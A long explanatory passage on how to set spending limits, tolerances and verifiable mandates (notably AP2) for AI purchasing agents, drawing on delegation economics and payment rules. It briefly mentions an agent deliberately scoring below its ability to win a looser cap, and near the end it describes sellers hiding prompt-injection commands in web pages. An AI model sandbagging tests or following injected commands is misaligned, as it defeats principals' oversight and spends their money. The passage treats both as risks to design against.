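Offering several caps and letting the agent choose doesn't solve this problem, because a heavily biased agent would pick the loosest cap, and that is the agent the principal most wants to restrict. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any such menu. Noam Tanner likewise found that a simple cap is best for any mix of agents, although for some kinds of preference the principal gains by offering a choice between a cap and a gap.

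The principal can test an agent and set its cap by its score, but whether this helps depends on how capability and bias are related. An AI agent can deliberately score below its ability, but not above it. If more capable agents are less biased, the principal can give higher caps for better scores and do as well as if they knew each agent's bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the principal would want to give lower caps for better scores, but a capable agent could get a higher cap by scoring badly on purpose. The test is then worthless, and every agent should get the same cap. Before a company raises an agent's spending limit because it did well on a benchmark, it should have some evidence about whether capability and bias go together.

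He and colleagues have a simpler answer for a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent could have. The best random rule for that bias also gives the best worst-case guarantee when the true bias might be smaller.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal should let an AI make every kind of decision only if its values almost perfectly match their own. For a particular kind of decision, they can accept a considerable mismatch if the AI knows enough more than they do. This favours a mandate to buy a printer over a mandate to handle the shopping.

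In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. She can't see inside, so she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can look in another box, which lets him rule out one of the three values. If he wanted what Alice wants, she would get about 2.33 by letting him decide. But Bob values every opened box at either 4 more than Alice does or 3 less, with equal probability. His choices then give her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. His bias averages only 0.5 upwards, but it varies enough to outweigh the benefit of his extra knowledge.

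*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that recommends medical treatments and might be helpful or hostile. The doctors can't tell which, so they control how many patients its advice can affect by choosing what information to give it. If they know that only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI can distinguish 1% of patients from the rest, then even a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. As the doctors worry more about hostility, they should stop relying on the AI first for groups where they already have a good idea who needs treatment, and last for groups where the odds of needing it are close to even. A household could treat purchases the same way, since an agent adds little when someone always buys the same printer paper and more when they have no idea which printer to get.

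### Bias and random error

An agent can also make unbiased errors, by misreading a page or misjudging what the office needs. Suppose it is equally likely to spend 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. With full discretion the average loss is 0.01, the same as for an agent that always overspends by 0.1. The best cap is also 0.9 for both agents, but it works for a different reason.

The cap helps with a biased agent because that agent overspends on every purchase, whereas it helps with an error-prone agent because very high requests are probably mistakes. The right amount is never above 1, so an agent that errs downwards never asks for more than 0.9, and every request above 0.9 comes from an upward error. The cap lowers the average loss to 0.0093, a smaller improvement than with the biased agent because half the errors are downward. Adding a floor at 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.0087. The floor would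 not help with an agent that always overspends by 0.1, because that agent never spends less than 0.1.

The difference grows over many purchases. After 100 purchases, a steady $20 bias has cost $2,000, while random $20 errors mostly cancel out and typically leave the total off by about $200. The principal can also spot a steady bias in the purchase records and tell the agent to aim $20 lower, which may work if the bias is just a habit of the software. That instruction wouldn't reduce random errors, and it would make an unbiased agent spend too little.

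If a bank's customers all use the same model, even errors that look random may not cancel out, because one flaw can affect every customer at once.

### What the mandate doesn't mention

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what to do in every circumstance, and practically every contract is incomplete. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete in the same way. People manage with incomplete contracts because law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could fill the gaps as a person would.

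The instruction "Buy a printer for up to $200" leaves out that the printer has to work with the office's laptops, and that a cheap model that needs a $90 cartridge every month is a bad buy. A good assistant would assume both. The principal could add these conditions, but there would always be another one they hadn't thought of. That is a reason to give the agent some discretion, since otherwise nobody handles what the mandate left out. Discretion also adds a new kind of bias, because the agent may fill the gaps differently than the principal would.

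Bergemann and colleagues make the related point that rewards can depend only on what an evaluator can identify, and rules have the same limitation. Software can easily compare a final total with a cap, but judging whether a printer suits the office is harder. Tightening the cap therefore puts more pressure on price than on quality.

### What the models leave out

The models mostly treat a purchase as one number. The economist Andreas Kleiner points out that the delegation literature has focused on one-dimensional decisions. A real agent also chooses the seller, the quantity and the delivery date. Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, come a little closer. They study an organisation that buys through a division that is too relaxed about the budget, from a supplier that alone knows its costs. The organisation should give the division full flexibility below a cap on expected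 spending. Under some further assumptions about the supplier's costs, it can instead set a maximum price for each quantity. A principal could do the same by allowing, for example, $200 for one printer and $380 for two.

The standard model also has only one purchase, so the agent can't split an order into smaller ones, and an overspend today doesn't reduce what is left for tomorrow. Sellers don't raise their prices when they learn the cap. The agent knows the circumstances perfectly, whereas software sometimes misreads a web page. The principal can't answer a question halfway through, so the model can't represent a rule that lets the agent exceed the cap after a costly check.

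The model's most important omission for a spending limit is probably that purchases can fail. In the model, an agent that runs into the cap spends exactly the cap, which assumes the shop has a printer at every price. This assumption fits the officials who trimmed their contracts, but not the purchases that never happened.

Suppose instead that a purchase falls through whenever the agent with the 0.1 bias wants to spend more than 0.9, and that having no printer is as bad as missing the right amount by $100. The cap now blocks one purchase in five, and the average loss is 0.058, nearly six times the loss with no cap. If a failed purchase is worse than a $20 overspend, the cap shouldn't block any amount this agent would normally want to spend. It would have to be at least $320, which is more than the principal would ever want to spend, and it would only stop mistakes and fraud.

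Most shopping falls between these two cases. An office that can't buy the $290 printer can probably find a decent one for $280, but someone flying to a wedding may have only one flight that arrives in time.

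## Set the limit and the size of the tolerance

A $200 limit with a 10% tolerance allows the same printers as a $220 limit. If the tolerance does nothing else, the principal may as well set a $220 limit with no tolerance.

That is right whenever the principal has already named their walk-away price and puts no conditions on the extra. Someone who would pay at most $200, with tax and delivery included, should set a hard limit of $200, because any payment above that would be wrong. Someone whose walk-away price is $220 should set the limit at $220. Adding a tolerance can do harm, because the principal may have already left some room in the figure. If they round $200 up to $220 to be safe and then accept a default tolerance of 10%, they have agreed to pay up to $242.

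### What a tolerance can do that a higher cap can't

The two rules can lead an agent to act differently when the $200 is an estimate. People often name a figure before they have looked at any printers. The $200 is then a rough guide for the agent's search, and the tolerance shows how far off the guess might be. An agent given only the $220 figure might treat a $215 printer as comfortably within budget.

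Banks handle approximate terms by agreeing in advance how much variation they allow. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), which most such letters follow, defines "on or about" a date as any day from five days before it to five days after, so the buyer can give an approximate date that the bank can still check.

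A principal can also allow the extra only for certain causes. US government supply contracts can include the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.211-16 Variation in Quantity* (1984). Under this clause, the government accepts a delivery over or under the ordered quantity only if loading, shipping, packing or normal manufacturing allowances caused the difference, and only up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets.

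For the printer, the principal could allow a price of up to $200 and a final total of up to $220 after tax and shipping. The $189 printer, at $210.12 in total, is allowed. A $214 printer with free delivery, from a shop that charges no sales tax, would break this rule but pass a single $220 cap. Any tolerance that software can check amounts to a fixed set of permitted payments. This one amounts to two caps, one on the price and one on the final total, and no single cap permits the same set.

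US mortgage rules go further and give each kind of cost its own tolerance. Under one set of rules from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a lender can't raise its own origination charge above the estimate. The combined total for title services from a company the lender picked or suggested, government recording fees and a few similar charges can exceed its estimate by up to 10%. If that estimate was $1,000, a $100 recording fee could double without breaking the rule, as long as nothing else in the group went up. Other charges can change freely. HousingWire lists property insurance and prepaid interest among the charges without a limit under the newer version of these rules. The lender gets the least room on the costs it controls or can look up, and that is a sensible pattern for an agent's mandate too.

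A tolerance also marks the payments that relied on it. If an agent pays forty invoices and six of them used the tolerance, someone can review those six. If the principal raised the cap instead, a $215 payment would look like any other. The principal can also charge for using the extra, or hide the tolerance from sellers, who might otherwise raise their prices to take advantage of it.

### Find the point where both mistakes cost the same

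To choose the size of the tolerance, the principal can start by listing the quoted price and final total of past orders and sorting the gaps by cause. At the printer shop, the gap is 8% tax plus $6 for shipping, so a $200 price becomes a total of $222. A firm that buys abroad will also find gaps from currency conversion, which vary more.

The gaps convert a price into a final total, but they don't measure what the principal is willing to pay. The best way to learn that is to ask the principal about real cases, such as whether they would still have wanted last month's printer at $215. The answer should count everything they would lose by going without. An office that has to print contracts tomorrow has a higher walk-away price than one that is replacing a spare.

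Suppose the principal typed "$200" and can't be reached. If they meant everything included, their walk-away price W is $200. If they meant the price tag, W is $222 at this shop. They may also have had something vaguer in mind, so assume every value of W from $200 to $222 is equally likely.

The best cap c is the point where the expected loss from paying equals the expected loss from refusing:

k × E[max(c − W, 0)] = E[max(W − c, 0)]

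E means the average over all possible values of W. The left side is the average amount by which a payment of c would exceed the walk-away price. The right side is the average value the principal would miss if the software refused to pay c. The number k is how much worse a dollar overspent is than a dollar of value missed. As c rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so they are equal at one value of c. The worse mistake is to refuse a payment below that value or to make one above it.

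With W spread evenly over $22, the condition becomes k(c − 200)²/44 = (222 − c)²/44, which gives c = (222 + 200√k)/(1 + √k). The printer's final total of $210.12 is close to the line:

| How the principal sees overspending | Best cap | Tolerance on $200 | The $210.12 printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as missing out (k = 1) | $211.00 | 5.5% | Allowed, 88 cents to spare |
| Twice as bad (k = 2) | $209.11 | 4.6% | Refused, $1.01 over |

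When k is 1, the best cap is the average of the possible walk-away prices. The answer for this printer changes when k passes about 1.38. A 10% tolerance would be too generous in both rows, because only one in eleven principals with these beliefs would still want the printer at $220.

The formula doesn't include how often final totals land near the cap, because that frequency cancels out. Raising the cap by a dollar affects only the purchases that fall within that dollar, and their number multiplies the loss on both sides. The frequency does help decide how much effort to put into the calculation. If one purchase in 500 comes in between $200 and $220, almost any tolerance in that range will do.

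This only works if the final total gives no information about the principal's walk-away price. If every shop has raised its prices, for example, the principal would probably accept a higher total than they had in mind. The theory of delegation also supports a lower cap for an agent that leans towards spending.

### A percentage or a fixed amount

Costs like tax and tips grow with the price, and costs like shipping mostly don't. Suppose the limit applies to the price and the tolerance has to cover tax and shipping at the printer shop:

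| Price | Tax and shipping | 10% tolerance | $20 tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $7.60 | $2.00, too small | $12.40 to spare |
| $189 | $21.12 | $18.90, too small | $1.12 short |
| $2,000 | $166.00 | $34.00 to spare | $146.00 short |

A tolerance of 8% plus $6 fits every row, and the principal can calculate it from the past gaps. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.701 Supply contracts* also advises contracting officers against using a standard percentage. They should base the tolerance on normal practice for the item, keep it no larger than necessary, and normally stay within 10% either way. Contracts may add a flat $250 threshold for deliveries beyond the tolerance. The government can keep excess goods worth up to $250 without paying. Above that, it can either return them at the contractor's expense or keep them and pay the contract price. A flat amount makes sense because the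 paperwork for a few surplus boxes costs about the same on a small contract as on a large one.

Separate tolerances on quantity and price also multiply. In the forum post *tolerance allowed*, a banking specialist works through an order for 100 pieces at €100 each, with a 7% tolerance on both the number of pieces and the unit price. At the top of both ranges, 107 pieces at €107 cost €11,449, or 14.49% more than the original €10,000. The specialist adds that the buyer is still safe if the total on the letter of credit stays fixed. The standard rule on quantities, as quoted in the ICC digital library, likewise allows 5% more or less than the stated quantity of goods such as grain or oil, provided the total payment stays within the credit.

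The most detailed evidence on fixed percentages comes from cryptocurrency trading. On Uniswap, an exchange run by software, the price can move during the roughly 13 seconds before a trade goes through. Traders therefore set a "slippage tolerance", which is how much the price can worsen before the trade fails. But bots can see pending trades, so a bot can buy just before a trader does, pushing the price up to the trader's limit, and sell right afterwards at a profit.

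Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, looked for the tolerance that best balances the risk of a failed trade against the risk of a sandwich attack. The attacking bot has to pay two transaction fees, so an attack that earns less than the fees loses money. If each fee is $4, a trader is safe as long as the tolerance is worth less than $8, which is 8% of a $100 trade but only 0.08% of a $10,000 trade. Uniswap suggested 0.5% for trades of every size, which was needlessly tight for small trades and far too loose for large ones.

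They tested both approaches on price data from January 2021, simulating a trade in each of 120,000 consecutive blocks (the batches in which trades go through). These are the results for $10,000 trades in the busiest pair of currencies:

| | Uniswap's 0.5% | Heimbach and Wattenhofer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that failed at first | 253 | 6,814 |
| Trades a bot could profitably attack | 119,747 | 0 |
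| Average extra cost, as a share of the trade | 0.51% | 0.014% |

The better rule caused 27 times as many failed trades but still saved far more money overall, because a failed trade costs only about $1.50 in fees, plus any price change before the next attempt. The simulation assumes that every profitable attack happens, so the real savings would have been smaller. The result also depends on cheap retries, so a buyer who needs the last seat on a flight should set a looser tolerance.

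To estimate how often a tolerance would fail, Heimbach and Wattenhofer looked at how far prices had moved in recent blocks. If 5% of past moves were larger than the tolerance, they expected about 5% of trades to fail. With 200 blocks, their estimates of the tolerance that would fail 1% of the time were off by more than half in several currency pairs, but with 2,000 blocks the error was roughly a tenth or less. Two hundred blocks contain only about two moves from the largest 1%. Similarly, a household with forty receipts can estimate the usual gap between price and final total, but its estimate of a once-in-a-hundred gap wouldn't be very reliable.

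### Let purchases share the slack

Suppose an agent makes twenty purchases a month for a company. The final totals are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10.

The company could cap each purchase at $120, two standard deviations above the average. Each purchase has a 2.3% chance of going over. The chance that all twenty purchases in a month stay under is 0.977 to the twentieth power, or about 63%, so the software has a 37% chance of refusing at least one. The cap would still let the agent spend as much as $2,400 a month.

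Or the company could set one cap on the month's total. The average total is $2,000, and its standard deviation is $10 × √20, or about $44.70, because expensive and cheap purchases partly cancel out. A cap two standard deviations above the average is $2,089, and the total has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding it. Compared with separate caps, this reduces both the money at risk and the chance of a refusal. To get the same 2.3% chance with separate caps, the company would have to raise each one to about $130.50, which puts $2,610 at risk.

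*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, uses a pool like this with no tolerance at all. The software blocks any payment that would take the day's total of accepted payments over the daily budget. An unusually expensive purchase can still go through if cheaper ones have left enough of the budget unspent.

The savings depend on the errors being independent. If a supplier raises all its prices, or the currency falls, or the same flaw in an AI model affects every purchase, the totals rise together. The standard deviation of the sum is $10 × √(20 × (1 + 19r)), where r is the correlation between any two purchases:

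| Correlation | Chance of exceeding $2,089 | Pooled cap needed for a 2.3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | $2,089 |
| 0.1 | 12% | $2,152 |
| 0.3 | 22% | $2,232 |
| 1 | 33% | $2,400 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes trouble five times as likely. At a correlation of 1, the pooled cap has to equal the sum of the separate caps, so pooling has no benefit. A principal who sizes a pool from a few calm months will probably underestimate the correlation.

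A single large error does a different kind of damage, because it uses up money that later, correct purchases need. Suppose the agent orders ten of something instead of one, and the order costs $1,000. Early in the month, the pool covers it, so the software pays. That leaves $1,089 for nineteen purchases that will cost about $1,900, so eight or nine of them will be refused. A separate cap of $120 per purchase would have stopped the $1,000 order.

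The answer is to have both, with a loose cap on each purchase and a tight one on the total. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, has a maximum for each payment and also checks it against rolling daily, weekly and monthly limits. In the company's case, a cap of $150 per purchase would almost never block a normal order, since $150 is five standard deviations above the average. It would still limit the damage from any one mistake to about $50 more than a typical purchase. (Real prices produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, so the true rate of wrong refusals would be somewhat higher.)

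A pool also blocks late purchases rather than the expensive ones that separate caps would block, and the purchase on the 30th might matter most. The agent can move money between purposes in ways the principal wouldn't choose. If it spends little on printer paper, it has more left for travel, though the company may not want more travel. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a theoretical paper on regulation, analyzes a formal version of this problem. It finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the goods are poor substitutes, and that trading is never the best of the available tools when the benefits of the goods are independent. Twenty orders of similar office supplies make a good pool, but printer paper, flights and legal fees probably need separate pools.

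### Charge for the overrun instead of forbidding it

The principal can also let the agent go over the limit but count each dollar above it as more than a dollar. For example, if each dollar above $200 counts as $1.50, the $210.12 printer counts as $215.18. Suppose a slower printer has a final total of $199. Under a strict $200 cap, the agent has to buy the slower one, however much better the other is. If the extra dollars count as $1.50 each, it should buy the faster printer only if that printer is worth at least $16.18 more to the principal.

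In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. His example is pollution, where the regulator can tax emissions or fix a standard. The two do equally well when the regulator has perfect information, but they differ when factories know their own cleanup costs and the regulator doesn't. Under a tax, factories with high costs clean up less than those with low costs, whereas under a standard they all clean up the same amount.

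In the case of a spending limit, the clean air is money left unspent, and the cost of producing it is the value of the purchases that the agent gives up. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a cap is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

Here σ is the principal's uncertainty about the cost of saving one more dollar, and C″ is how fast that cost rises as the agent saves more. B″, which is zero or negative, measures how fast the benefit of saving another dollar falls as savings grow, or equivalently, how much worse each further dollar of overspending is than the one before. If Δ is positive, the charge is better.

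Suppose each extra dollar saved in a month costs one cent more in lost value than the one before (C″ = 0.01), and the principal's estimate of that cost is typically off by 20 cents (σ = 0.20). A principal with ample savings values every saved dollar equally, so B″ is 0 and the charge is better by $2 a month. A principal whose rent is due might find each overspent dollar two cents worse than the last (B″ = −0.02). The formula gives −$2, so the cap is better by $2 a month.

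Weitzman also found that the case for a charge is stronger when there are many independent units. If ten independent agents share the second principal's spending, each with the same uncertainty, their individual overruns tend to cancel out, as in the pool. The harm from variation falls from $4 to 40 cents while the gain from flexibility stays at $2, so the charge is better by $1.60. But if the ten agents run on the same model, they may all overspend at once, which would make the cap better again.

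He was still wary of charges, because they can go disastrously wrong in more situations than fixed quantities can. If C″ is close to zero, a slight error in setting the charge produces a huge change in spending. An AI agent adds another risk, because a charge works only if someone takes it into account. A company can deduct it from the budget of the department whose manager directs the agent. If the principal just tells the agent to count each extra dollar as $1.50, the charge works only if the agent does the sum as instructed. Either way, a charge doesn't cap the loss, so it needs a hard limit as a backstop.

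### Test the cap before switching it on

Before imposing a cap, the principal can look at the past payments it would have blocked. If they are glad that most of those payments were made, the cap is too low.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) includes a check of this kind. It compares two programs that ran the same AI model on 80 command-line tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort. O'Connor's program had a cap of $5 per task and OpenAI's Codex CLI had none, which might have made the comparison unfair. But O'Connor's program never reached the cap, and its most expensive task cost $2.66. Codex went over $5 on one task at low effort, one at medium and two at high, with a maximum of $12.66.

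O'Connor then recalculated the Codex bill as if every run had stopped at $5. The total fell by 4.1% at low effort, 13.4% at medium and 17.5% at high, where the cap affected two of the 80 tasks. The recalculation can't show whether those two runs would have finished the job under a $5 cap, which a principal would need to know before counting the savings.

PayPal runs the test on live spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes the company's gateway to AI models, which more than 12,000 developers use. New caps start in "shadow mode", in which the software shows people how close they are to the cap but blocks nothing. Administrators can also test a draft cap against the month's spending so far, because a cap switched on directly counts that spending and can block people immediately. Once a cap is in force, people typically get a warning email at 90% and a block at 100%.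 A business unit can ask for a higher cap, up to a maximum that central administrators have locked.

Past payments can mislead if an earlier limit shaped them. The purchases it blocked aren't on record, so testing the same limit against those payments would make it look harmless. Shadow mode avoids this problem if the agent doesn't know about the limit being tested and so has no reason to switch to cheaper printers.

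The number of payments matters too. If none of 80 past purchases exceeded the proposed cap, the true share of purchases that would exceed it could still be as high as about 3.7%, because at that rate all 80 would stay within the cap about one time in twenty. A cap that would have blocked nothing in a year can still be worth having, as Knight Capital's losses showed.

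## Write the tolerance into a mandate that software can check

After choosing a limit and a tolerance, a principal has to record them in a form that other companies' software can apply. The shop and the card issuer never see the chat where the principal typed "up to $200". Their programs receive a data file, compare the payment with it, and accept or refuse the payment.

AP2 has a public format for such a mandate. Google released version 0.2 in 2026, adding features for purchases that an agent makes while the principal is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

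### From an open mandate to a closed one

AP2 splits the mandate in two. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and the *payment mandate* covers how it may pay. Both start out *open*, meaning they contain constraints but don't specify a purchase, because nobody knows yet which printer the agent will find. The agent later adds *closed* mandates, which specify a single purchase and its final total.

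For the printer, the steps in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* would go like this:

1. The agent turns "buy a printer for up to $200" into two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model involved, shows them to the principal. The principal approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the finished checkout.
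4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
5. The credential provider, the firm that supplies the card details, checks the open and closed payment mandates. If they match, it releases a payment token that stands in for the card number.
6. The shop checks the open and closed checkout mandates. Its payment processor checks the payment mandates again and takes the money.

The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief with a copy can't use them without the matching private key. The closed payment mandate includes a *hash*, a short code that software computes from the text of the shop's signed checkout. If the shop raised the total by a cent afterwards, the hash would no longer match.

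In step 1, the AI agent drafts the limits it will later have to keep. If it writes $2,000 by mistake, the principal's main chance to catch the error is on the screen in step 2. A mandate therefore has to be short enough for people to read properly, which is a reason to keep tolerances simple.

AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates last an hour, which is long enough to buy a printer but too short for an agent waiting for a fare to drop.

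### What version 0.2 can check

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists eight types of constraint for payments. These five deal with how much the agent pays, to whom and when:

| Constraint | When a payment passes |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The amount is between an optional minimum and a maximum, and the currency is the same |
| Budget | The amount plus all earlier payments under the mandate is no more than a maximum |
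| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has payments left |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on a list |
| Execution date | The payment date is between an earliest and a latest date |

The other three restrict the card or account, restrict the company that starts a bank payment, and link the payment mandate to its checkout mandate. A budget works only if someone keeps a running total of spending. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework in which the companies involved would share such records.

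For the checkout, the principal can list allowed shops and acceptable products. The agent has to buy the listed quantity and nothing else, so it can't add a cable to the order. The list consists of product identifiers, so the principal can't authorise just "a printer". Somebody, probably the agent, first has to find acceptable models for the principal to approve.

The amount check has no tolerance. AP2's sample payment mandate has a $200 maximum, which it records as 20000 cents. The printer's final total is 21012 cents, so it fails, and so would a total of 20001. The currency must also match, so a €100 charge fails a dollar mandate at any exchange rate.

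AP2 classes a payment that breaks a constraint as a "terminal error". A verifier that doesn't recognise a type of constraint must also reject the payment, but with a different error, which can serve as a signal to ask the principal for direct approval. It is a little odd that the route to approval is less obvious when a printer is one cent over the limit than when the shop doesn't recognise a constraint. After a terminal error, the agent can presumably still ask the principal to sign a new mandate.

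That leaves two ways to add a tolerance. The principal can write 22000 as the maximum, which works with any verifier that supports AP2, or someone can define a new type of constraint.

### Dollars or cents

AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example beneath the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget constraint is even less clear, because its definition specifies only a "number", with no unit, and its example is 1000.00. In August 2026, the documentation was still at version 0.2 and still contained the 100.50 example.

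The mistake can go in either direction:

| The principal wants | The mandate contains | The verifier assumes | Real cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 200 | Cents | $2 |
| $200 | 20000 | Dollars | $20,000 |

If a cap is mistakenly set at $2, somebody notices as soon as it blocks the first purchase, but a mistaken $20,000 cap can go unnoticed for months because every ordinary payment passes. Before relying on a mandate, a principal should try a payment just above the intended limit and check that it fails.

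AP2 expresses amounts in each currency's standard smallest unit, which isn't always a hundredth of the main unit. Japanese payments have nothing smaller than a yen, so 20000 means ¥20,000. Kuwait divides its dinar into 1,000 fils, so 20000 means 20 dinars. Software that always multiplies by 100 would set a yen cap a hundred times too high.

The allowed-payees example has a similar flaw. AP2 requires an ID for each shop, but the shop in the example has only a name and a website. The rule doesn't specify which field the verifier should rely on when the name matches but the website doesn't.

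These small errors in a young specification are easy to fix, but they matter because a mandate passes through several companies' software. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, payment protocols will diverge in how they represent consent and constraints. With these errors, even two programs written to follow the same protocol could give different results.

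### A tolerance for the printer

Under AP2, anyone who defines a new constraint has to supply a unique type name, a schema (a list of its fields) and an evaluation algorithm. AP2 recommends starting the name with a web domain the author controls, written backwards, so that two companies don't choose the same name.

The constraint could hold the two caps suggested earlier, $200 on the price and $220 on the final total, and require that only tax and shipping account for the difference. A verifier needs the separate figures to check this, but the payment mandate contains only the total. The breakdown belongs in the shop's signed checkout, so the constraint has to go in the checkout mandate, where the shop checks it. It could look like this:

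```json
{
  "type": "com.example.checkout.price_and_total",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_price": 20000,
  "max_total": 22000
}
```

All four fields are required, and both amounts are whole numbers of cents. The agent must not be able to hide any of them. For privacy, AP2 lets an agent withhold parts of a mandate that a verifier doesn't need. An agent can safely hide a shop from a list of allowed shops, because that only removes an option, but hiding `max_total` would remove a limit.

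The shop's software would evaluate the constraint in four steps:

1. Fail if the checkout is in another currency or doesn't list item prices, tax and shipping separately.
2. Add up the item prices before tax. Fail if the sum is above `max_price`.
3. Add tax and shipping to that sum. Fail if the checkout's total is higher than the result, since the shop must have added some other fee.
4. Fail if the total is above `max_total`. Otherwise pass.

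The numbers are in cents, so nothing needs rounding. A percentage would need a rounding rule, because 10% of $19.99 is 199.9 cents and two programs might round it differently.

Six offers show how the rule behaves:

| Offer | Price | Tax | Shipping | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original printer | $189 | $15.12 | $6 | $210.12 | Pass |
| A slightly dearer one | $199 | $15.92 | $6 | $220.92 | Fail, total too high |
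| One with a $9 service fee | $180 | $14.40 | $6 | $209.40 | Fail, extra fee |
| One with free delivery and no tax | $214 | $0 | $0 | $214.00 | Fail, price too high |
| The same $214, split differently | $190 | $0 | $24 | $214.00 | Pass |
| One with a $10 coupon | $205 | $15.60 | $6 | $216.60 | Fail, price too high |

The coupon result is probably a wrong refusal, since the principal would pay only $195 before tax and shipping. An extra line in the algorithm could fix it. The split $214 is harder to handle because the shop writes the breakdown and can move part of the price into shipping. A separate cap on shipping would limit this, but the principal would have to choose another number.

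The shop also has a conflict of interest as a verifier, because it makes a sale only if the check passes. The principal should therefore put an ordinary amount range with a maximum of 22000 in the payment mandate as a backstop. The credential provider, which isn't the seller, checks that range. If the shop ignores the new constraint, the payment mandate still limits the agent to $220. The credential provider could check the breakdown too if the agent sent it the signed checkout, but the provider would then learn what the principal was buying, which AP2 tries to avoid.

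Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Verifiers have to reject constraints they don't recognise, so a shop that hasn't added this one would refuse even a $150 printer. Until many shops support it, the new constraint would cause more wrong refusals than a strict $200 cap. For now, most principals would do better to set the maximum at 22000 cents ($220) and put the condition about tax and shipping in the agent's instructions, although nobody would enforce it there.

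The algorithm could also require approval for totals within the tolerance. It would pass totals up to $200, fail those above $220, and return the "unresolved" error for anything in between, so that the principal could come back and decide. This would be a broader use of the error than AP2 intends, which is for cases where the verifier can't tell whether a purchase conforms. But AP2 already lets a shop bring the principal back when the shop is unsure that it can meet the principal's needs.

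### Where other systems leave room

Mastercard developed its own format, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, for consumers, merchants and card issuers to rely on. According to Kaushik, AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate the principal's consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how they prove it. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard has used it for a live purchase of a coffee.

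A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists the constraints in Verifiable Intent. They cover allowed merchants, line items, payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence, much as in AP2. The list includes no tolerance, so a principal would again have to include any leeway in the maximum.

Other payment systems fix different things in advance:

| System | What the payer approves | Can the charge be higher? |
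|---|---|---|
| AP2 amount range | A maximum | Not at the time of the check |
| x402 "exact" | One amount | No |
| x402 "up to" | A maximum | No |
| UK variable recurring payments | A maximum per payment and per period | No |
| European authenticated payment | One amount to one payee | Only if the payer authenticates again |
| Card payment with a network allowance | One amount | Yes, by a percentage that the network sets |

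x402 is a protocol for paying for online services, often in cryptocurrency and often in tiny amounts. In its "exact" scheme, the agent signs a transfer of a specific sum, say one cent for a news article. That doesn't work when nobody knows the price until the job is finished, as when an AI model charges by the length of its answer. In the "up to" scheme, the agent therefore signs a maximum, and the seller charges for what the agent used. But the seller also measures the use. Unless the agent can check the meter, it should plan on paying the maximum.

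UK bank customers can use variable recurring payments to let a payment company make payments of varying size from their account. The customer approves the limits once, and the bank refuses anything above them. The country's largest banks have to support these payments for transfers between a customer's own accounts. If an electricity bill is usually £90 and reaches £140 in winter, a £150 limit covers it without a tolerance. This resembles an AP2 amount range combined with a budget.

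European law is stricter about single payments. When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, perhaps with a code or fingerprint, the EU's technical rules link the authentication to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. A shop that expects the amount to rise can ask the customer to approve a higher figure and then charge less. The rule assumes that the payer sees the amount, so it fits less well with an open mandate, where the principal approves a maximum and the agent finds the amount later.

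Card networks instead add an allowance, such as the 15% for online grocers in Visa's 2019 rule, on top of the authorized amount. The principal may not know about these allowances, which can push a charge above the mandate's maximum because the credential provider checks the amount before the card payment begins. To be sure of paying no more than $200 under the 15% rule, the principal would have to set the maximum at $173.91.

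Many products for agents have only a cap, and decline any payment that exceeds it. Stripe's spending controls do this when a shop asks for authorisation. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, launched in June 2026, lets a business choose what its agents may buy and how much they may spend, and enforces those limits at the point of payment, The Paypers reports. A company that uses such a product and wants a tolerance has to include it in the cap. This is usually better than relying on a network rule, because the company chooses the size of the tolerance.

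### Simple limits and conditional ones

The argument for simple pass-or-fail limits is that an attacker may take over the agent. The agent takes some of its instructions from web pages, and a seller can hide commands in them (a *prompt injection*). AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, so they treat every AI model in the process as a potential attacker and require the checks to run in *deterministic code*, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The mandate then limits the loss even if the agent is compromised. A limit such as "$200, or a bit more if there's a good reason" would let the attacker make up a reason to spend more.

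Simple limits are also easy to audit. The principal, the shop and the bank can each rerun the check a year later and get the same result, without having to judge what the principal would have wanted. Verifiers also have a commercial reason to prefer simple limits, since a shop that guesses the principal's wishes wrong could end up in a dispute.

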